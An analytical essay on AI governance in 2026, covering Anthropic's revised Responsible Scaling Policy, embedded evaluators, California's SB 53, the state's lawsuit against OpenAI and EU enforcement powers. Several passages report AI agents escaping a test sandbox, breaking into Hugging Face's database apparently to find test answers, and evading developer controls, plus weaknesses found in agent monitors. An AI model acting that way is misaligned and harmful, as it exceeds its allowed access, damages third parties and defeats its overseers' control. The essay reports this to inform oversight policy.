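Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It also removed the duty to pause until Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, instead separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic hopes to advance but "cannot commit to following" alone.

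| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses | The same holds for well-funded teams, even if they try to steal the model |
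| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish the systems' capabilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | The systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating research, above all AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment | Neither top-tier states, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself can use the models to cause a catastrophe |

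The two columns differ most in the last row, where the stakes are highest. Anthropic also no longer lists the controls each level needs. Instead, it says a developer should make "a strong argument" for safety, and it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

Three kinds of disclosure partly replace the pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. By April it had met two of them, according to the Anthropic (2026) page that logs changes to the policy. In risk reports, due every three to six months, the company must state how dangerous it thinks its models are and why the benefits justify the risk. If that case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Outside reviewers see a minimally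 redacted version and publish their criticism, but this review is required only if a report covers "highly capable" models (those past the threshold for automating AI research) and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

An appendix on competitors keeps part of the pause. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case and its own protections are worse than theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

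These conditions leave out the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The appendix requires no delay in that case, though it is where the 2023 promise mattered most.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even where nothing required it to. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which gave a body other than management some control over how Anthropic was reviewed. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports, but it guaranteed access to the unredacted reports to only 200 or more employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

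Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross it if they greatly sped up progress while other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace level, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but it means a company could depend on AI for most of its research without triggering the strictest parts of the policy.

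### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's argument for the change runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger to the public depends on what all frontier developers do, not on one of them.
2. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.
3. No company can build the strongest safeguards by itself.
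4. Tests cannot show clearly that a model has crossed a threshold, so a pause would not persuade anyone else to follow.
5. Governments, which could bind everyone, are in no hurry to do so.

A promise to pause training unilaterally could make the world less safe, and a company should promise only what it can deliver regardless of what its rivals do.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a lone pause backfires. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Anthropic expects to cooperate while the other developer defects. That is plausible for a long pause by a company with a small lead, but much less plausible for a short one. Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says companies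 can and should do more of this. Neither company dropped out of the race as a result, although the slowdowns were modest by their own account.

Strong safeguards are hard to build, but that doesn't obviously support the conclusion. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Under the old policy, if nobody could build the safeguards a model needed, Anthropic would not train that model. The RAND finding shows that the pause might have been very long. Anthropic could have avoided a pause by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, and it deserves some credit for openly rejecting that option.

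Anthropic's best evidence concerns testing. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and arrived after more powerful models had come out. The company applied the stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty, but uncertain results are a poor basis for asking competitors to stop.

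Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, has argued more broadly that rigid commitments were a mistake. Anthropic's compliance record gives this view some support. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of some tests. It also admitted that it had not designed one set of tests around the sixfold margin, which its methods could not measure reliably. It found, too, that the three-month deadline pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

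However, all of these problems concern how to test, and Anthropic had already fixed several of them in its October 2024 revision, which made the testing rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Someone can agree with Karnofsky about brittle test schedules and still think Anthropic should have left its central promise in place.

Critics objected that others had relied on that promise. Anthropic's own history of the policy supports this objection. The company had hoped to start a "race to the top", and it credits the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. It also says the principles behind such frameworks informed laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Legislators who thought a leading developer would pause voluntarily had less reason to require it by law.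 Employees who joined because of the promise had a similar complaint.

Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and published every amendment. That is a fair answer to a charge of deception, but it is less reassuring to anyone deciding whether to trust the next promise. In a trust dilemma, a developer has little reason to hold back if a rival cancels its own promise on seeing what it would have to give up. Outsiders can learn more from the new risk reports than from the old policy, but the reports cannot force Anthropic to pause.

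### Competitor clauses elsewhere, and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had clauses about competitors before Anthropic's rewrite. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

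Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It named no standard of proof or minimum level of protection, and did not promise to tell the public.

The clauses differ most when a company knows little about its rivals, which is the usual situation. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it confirms that a competitor has acted recklessly. Anthropic's appendix requires a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence that its rivals are behind or safe, so without that evidence it can proceed. OpenAI's clause is therefore stronger as written, though OpenAI would judge the evidence itself.

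All three companies had made a simpler promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced with sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, if it could not keep the risk below them, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text made no exception based on what competitors did.

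A company can reconcile its competitor clause with the Seoul commitments by counting only the risk it adds to what others are already doing. The threshold then becomes easier to stay below as the rest of the industry becomes more dangerous. The Seoul text allows this because each company chooses its own thresholds, and no inspector or court checks the choice. Some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but those laws also enforce any competitor clause a framework contains.

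### Evaluators inside the company

A competitor clause can work as intended only if developers have reliable information about each other. Seven months after withdrawing its unconditional promise, Anthropic proposed a way to provide some of that information. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the whole industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

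The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. In his November outline of legislation, Amodei proposed making such evaluators compulsory.

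The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received equipment and workspace from Anthropic and could use its internal tools and systems.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the access given to six METR evaluators as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team. It excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Evaluators also work with other developers, and Anthropic judged that leaked architectural details would do more harm than the details would add to a risk assessment. METR must keep the six separate from its other staff.

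METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it makes the final decision about what falls into them. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers see only what the company selects and need its approval to publish.

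METR's earlier work suggests what reviewers can find with such access. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, METR reported, found several new vulnerabilities. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's August risk report under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, though it did neither. According to 春夏冬, the three reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limits, not to Anthropic's safeguards. They also doubted that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

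In a larger investigation, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks, up to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

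The figure matters because a model can count as highly capable under the RSP if the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further. Outside review then becomes compulsory for heavily redacted reports, and the main promises about competitors become relevant. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the unredacted text included a caveat missing from the public version, which was that the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

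That reader still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The study began before the October announcement and let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it is an imperfect test of the newer, narrower redaction rules. But the conflict will recur, because the facts that best show how fast a developer is moving also help its competitors.

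Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Anthropic's industry recommendations, for example, call for "strong arguments" but leave the details open. Publishing the evidence would also let scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose friendly ones.

Amodei and Anthropic compare the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The two arrangements provide similar access, but a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order changes and impose penalties, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. METR can publish a warning, but it cannot stop a training run. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic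 can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

The October terms partly address this criticism, because Anthropic gave up some control when it lost the ability to veto a report. But they do not change who can end the arrangement. No law requires Anthropic to keep embedded evaluators, so METR's place there depends on a contract and on the company's willingness to renew it. If Anthropic dismissed the team after a hostile report, the main sanction would be embarrassment.

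Funding is another difference from banking. Anthropic would like a pooled fund or a government to pay evaluators in the long run, but neither source exists yet, so it pays its other main partner, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. That would ease the staff shortage that SE Gyges complains of, but many of the new evaluators would work for a firm paid by the company they examine.

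## California's frontier AI law and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody else could enforce it. Since 1 January 2026, California has had some power to hold the largest developers to their commitments. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires them to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill than SB 53 by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. The law firm Steptoe notes that the final text left the audits out.

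### What the statute requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the act, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

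| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review every year |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery |
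| Send the same office a summary of risks from models used inside the company | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The act sets no minimum for any of them, so a company can comply more easily and reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

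A company may also rewrite its framework. It must publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification, but it needs nobody's approval. The act does not limit what counts as a justification, so a company could apparently just say that its rivals have no such rule. A developer could therefore drop a commitment as important as Anthropic's pause. The act does prevent a company from quietly ignoring a rule that is still on its website.

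The duty to report incidents depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to at least a billion dollars' worth of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Four kinds of event then count as critical safety incidents:

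1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

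If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public will learn little from these reports because the act exempts them from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services only has to publish anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

The office must review the incident reports it receives, but the act gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. Employees are therefore an important source of information. The act protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a breach of the act. An employee who is punished for this can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer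 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report an incident but faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the law a step forward but thought its penalties were relatively weak, even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

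### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, in an environment meant to isolate them. According to City & State PA (2026), the models found a way onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face concluded the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models got into five customer datasets. California later alleged in its complaint that about 700 AI agents attacked for roughly two and a half days.

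OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definitions, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and there is no sign that the break-in caused any of these. The fourth comes closer, because the models did get round OpenAI's controls. But it requires deception, and a model can get past a network barrier without deceiving anyone. Officials would also have had to find that the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage had materially increased.

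*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, LAist, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations, and describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed that bill.

On 21 August, OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

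The proposal would cover another incident like the Hugging Face one. SB 53 already covers some incidents inside a company, since the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The more useful part of the proposal is therefore a trigger that doesn't require an injury. But that trigger is narrow, and might not cover a model that escaped and took over someone's computers without exposing confidential data.

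OpenAI's motives drew the same suspicion as Anthropic's draft bill. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs of regulation could form a "moat" against newer competitors, though he accepted that such protections may be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. But the new duties would spare start-ups if they applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the framework duty does.

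Large companies face these costs too. OpenAI said its tighter security had required "substantial engineering work", used meaningful amounts of compute and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until stronger controls were ready.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in the law's first year. The accusations concern the duty to follow a published framework, which a company can breach without anyone being hurt.

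An early complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026).

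The September complaint is about a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defined three risk tiers for each category except manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory. But according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI gave no tiers in its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

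OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It had also put Astra in the framework's highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project replies that the framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger the summer's incidents had made most visible.

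The text of the two rules gives the complaint some support. Under SB 53, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the risk tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 appears to require it to publish a summary, and if it did not, it appears to have broken its framework.

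OpenAI could, however, point to the qualifications in its framework. It commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. A court might decide that these qualifications leave nothing to enforce, which would show other companies how to word their own frameworks to avoid enforcement.

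Having two frameworks also helps OpenAI. It designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework may go beyond them. A company with two frameworks can keep its more ambitious commitments out of the document the state enforces and treat them as voluntary. Breaking those commitments could still be unlawful if it made the company's public statements misleading, but that is harder to prove than a missed requirement.

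The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing public documents, which is the kind of detection SB 53 makes possible. It cannot take the matter to court itself, so any penalty depends on the attorney general.

### From subpoena to lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. In August, a coalition of attorneys general had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. On 30 September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

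On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint makes two kinds of claim, neither specific to AI. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other alleges a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

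Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these incidents public.

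If those figures are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the others, some of which may have been trivial. But the larger figure emerged only after investigators with legal powers began asking questions, which they did because one incident had harmed another company. Nothing in SB 53 would have prompted the same questions a few months earlier.

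The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants would produce $400,000, while counting a million misled customers the same way would produce $5 billion. The orders may matter more than either sum, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

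OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes in the summer. Their disclosures do not make OpenAI's precautions adequate, but an order against OpenAI alone would slow one developer while its rivals continued, at least until they changed their own practices for fear of being next.

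The case is at an early stage, and Bonta's allegations remain unproved. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

Bonta's reliance on older, general laws shows how limited SB 53 is. The act requires developers to publish, follow and report on their own rules, but it does not directly require them to take reasonable care when they test a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged this in the act's findings, where it sought "more transparency" and left safety to depend partly on developers "taking due care". The act provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its framework, whereas the older laws let Bonta seek an order against the conduct itself without showing that 50 lives were at risk.

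General law also has drawbacks, because a judge will have to decide after the damage, and with few precedents, what safeguards are adequate for an AI experiment. If the state sued under SB 53 because OpenAI had violated its framework, it could compare the company's conduct with the company's own text. The choice of laws in this suit does not prove that such a case would fail. Bonta could still bring one over the missing risk tiers, and until an attorney general does, nobody will know how much a court will demand of a vaguely worded framework.

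Bonta may also have leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement he signed with the company in 2025 before clearing its restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The commitments bind only OpenAI, so they are of little use as a rule for the industry.

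### Who would check

Six days before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. The report defends the law's basic design. Companies have most of the expertise, so they devise the safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check what they say. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws, instead of guessing now which rules will suit future models.

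California relies much more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they report. Ziosi and colleagues say the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. More immediately, officials must decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how to separate urgent incident reports from minor ones.

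The level of detail matters most for enforcement. If officials accept a framework that describes only a "holistic" judgement, they will have almost nothing to compare a company's conduct with. Requiring specific tests and thresholds would let them detect a breach, but it would also tie companies to methods that may soon be out of date, as Anthropic found with its early testing schedule.

Coverage is also difficult to check, because a developer knows how much compute it has used but outsiders usually have to estimate. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people outside the company could verify which developers the definitions cover.

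California could also bring back the audits that legislators removed in 2025. In September OpenAI backed bills to create a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Auditors would need criteria to audit against, but the Institute for Security and Technology found that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It expects these to take several years to develop.

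Expert staff are another constraint, and the state has to compete for them with the companies it oversees. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The agreed version creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The office is probably the most important difference from California's law, because its staff can learn how developers work before anything goes wrong.

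Congress could override both laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would preempt it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' most demanding AI bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If Congress copies the bills that passed, federal law will have the same gap between requiring a company to publish its safety rules and checking whether it follows them.

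## The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to test developers' models since 2 August 2026, a power SB 53 gives no Californian official. On that date the Commission could begin to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. The companies' duties had already applied for a year. During that year the AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, could discuss compliance with developers but could not punish them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, calls the Office's approach in that period very cooperative.

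Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must also test them, assess and reduce the dangers, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike California under SB 53, the Commission can find that a company did too little about a risk even if the company followed its own framework.

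The rules bind any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

### From a request to a recall

A case would normally begin with a request for documents and information. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for ignoring it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

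If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, its group of independent expert advisers, and it can appoint panel members to run the tests. The developer must give access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, and may have to hand over source code. This is full verification, but the tests only show how the model behaves now. Officials would still need the company's records to find out what went wrong in an earlier experiment.

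The Commission can then order the company to fix the problem, for example by adding safeguards. The company can try to avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

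Even a fine of 3% of turnover may be too small to influence the biggest decisions. A company certain to be caught would need a turnover of almost $47 billion for the maximum fine to match a hypothetical $1.4 billion gain from hiding a danger. An order to withdraw the model could cost the company more, because it would lose its European sales of the model for as long as the order lasted.

This sequence closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but it lacks the top step, licence revocation, because AI developers need no licence that the Commission could revoke. A recall would remove a model from European customers, but the developer could keep training and using it in California.

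### A threshold that developers measure themselves

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

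For a simple language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learned from. A hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would have taken about

6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is over the threshold. With half as many tokens it would have taken 0.9 × 10^25 and stayed under. Outsiders usually know neither number for a model whose developer keeps its details secret.

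The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25. As Ansari observed, nobody measures the figure independently. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

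The leading developers have little to gain from a false figure, because nobody would believe that their flagship models fell below the threshold. The weakness matters more for a company close to the threshold or one secretly training a large model. The AI Office can demand records in either case, but first it needs a reason to suspect something. Whistleblowers may be its best chance of getting one, and it has opened a confidential channel for them.

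### A voluntary code with legal weight

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into specific measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. Companies don't have to sign the code, but the Commission recognises it as a way to show compliance with the Act, so it is a hybrid of a voluntary commitment and a law. A company that leaves the code still has the legal duties and has to find another way to prove that it meets them, whereas Anthropic faced no comparable consequence when it withdrew its promise to pause.

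The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. The European Commission now counts most of the relevant companies as signatories.

Companies are not fined for refusing to sign the code of practice. A company that refuses has to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that the company may receive more requests for information and access. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so it may be more lenient with signatories. A company with Meta's legal department can probably bear these disadvantages.

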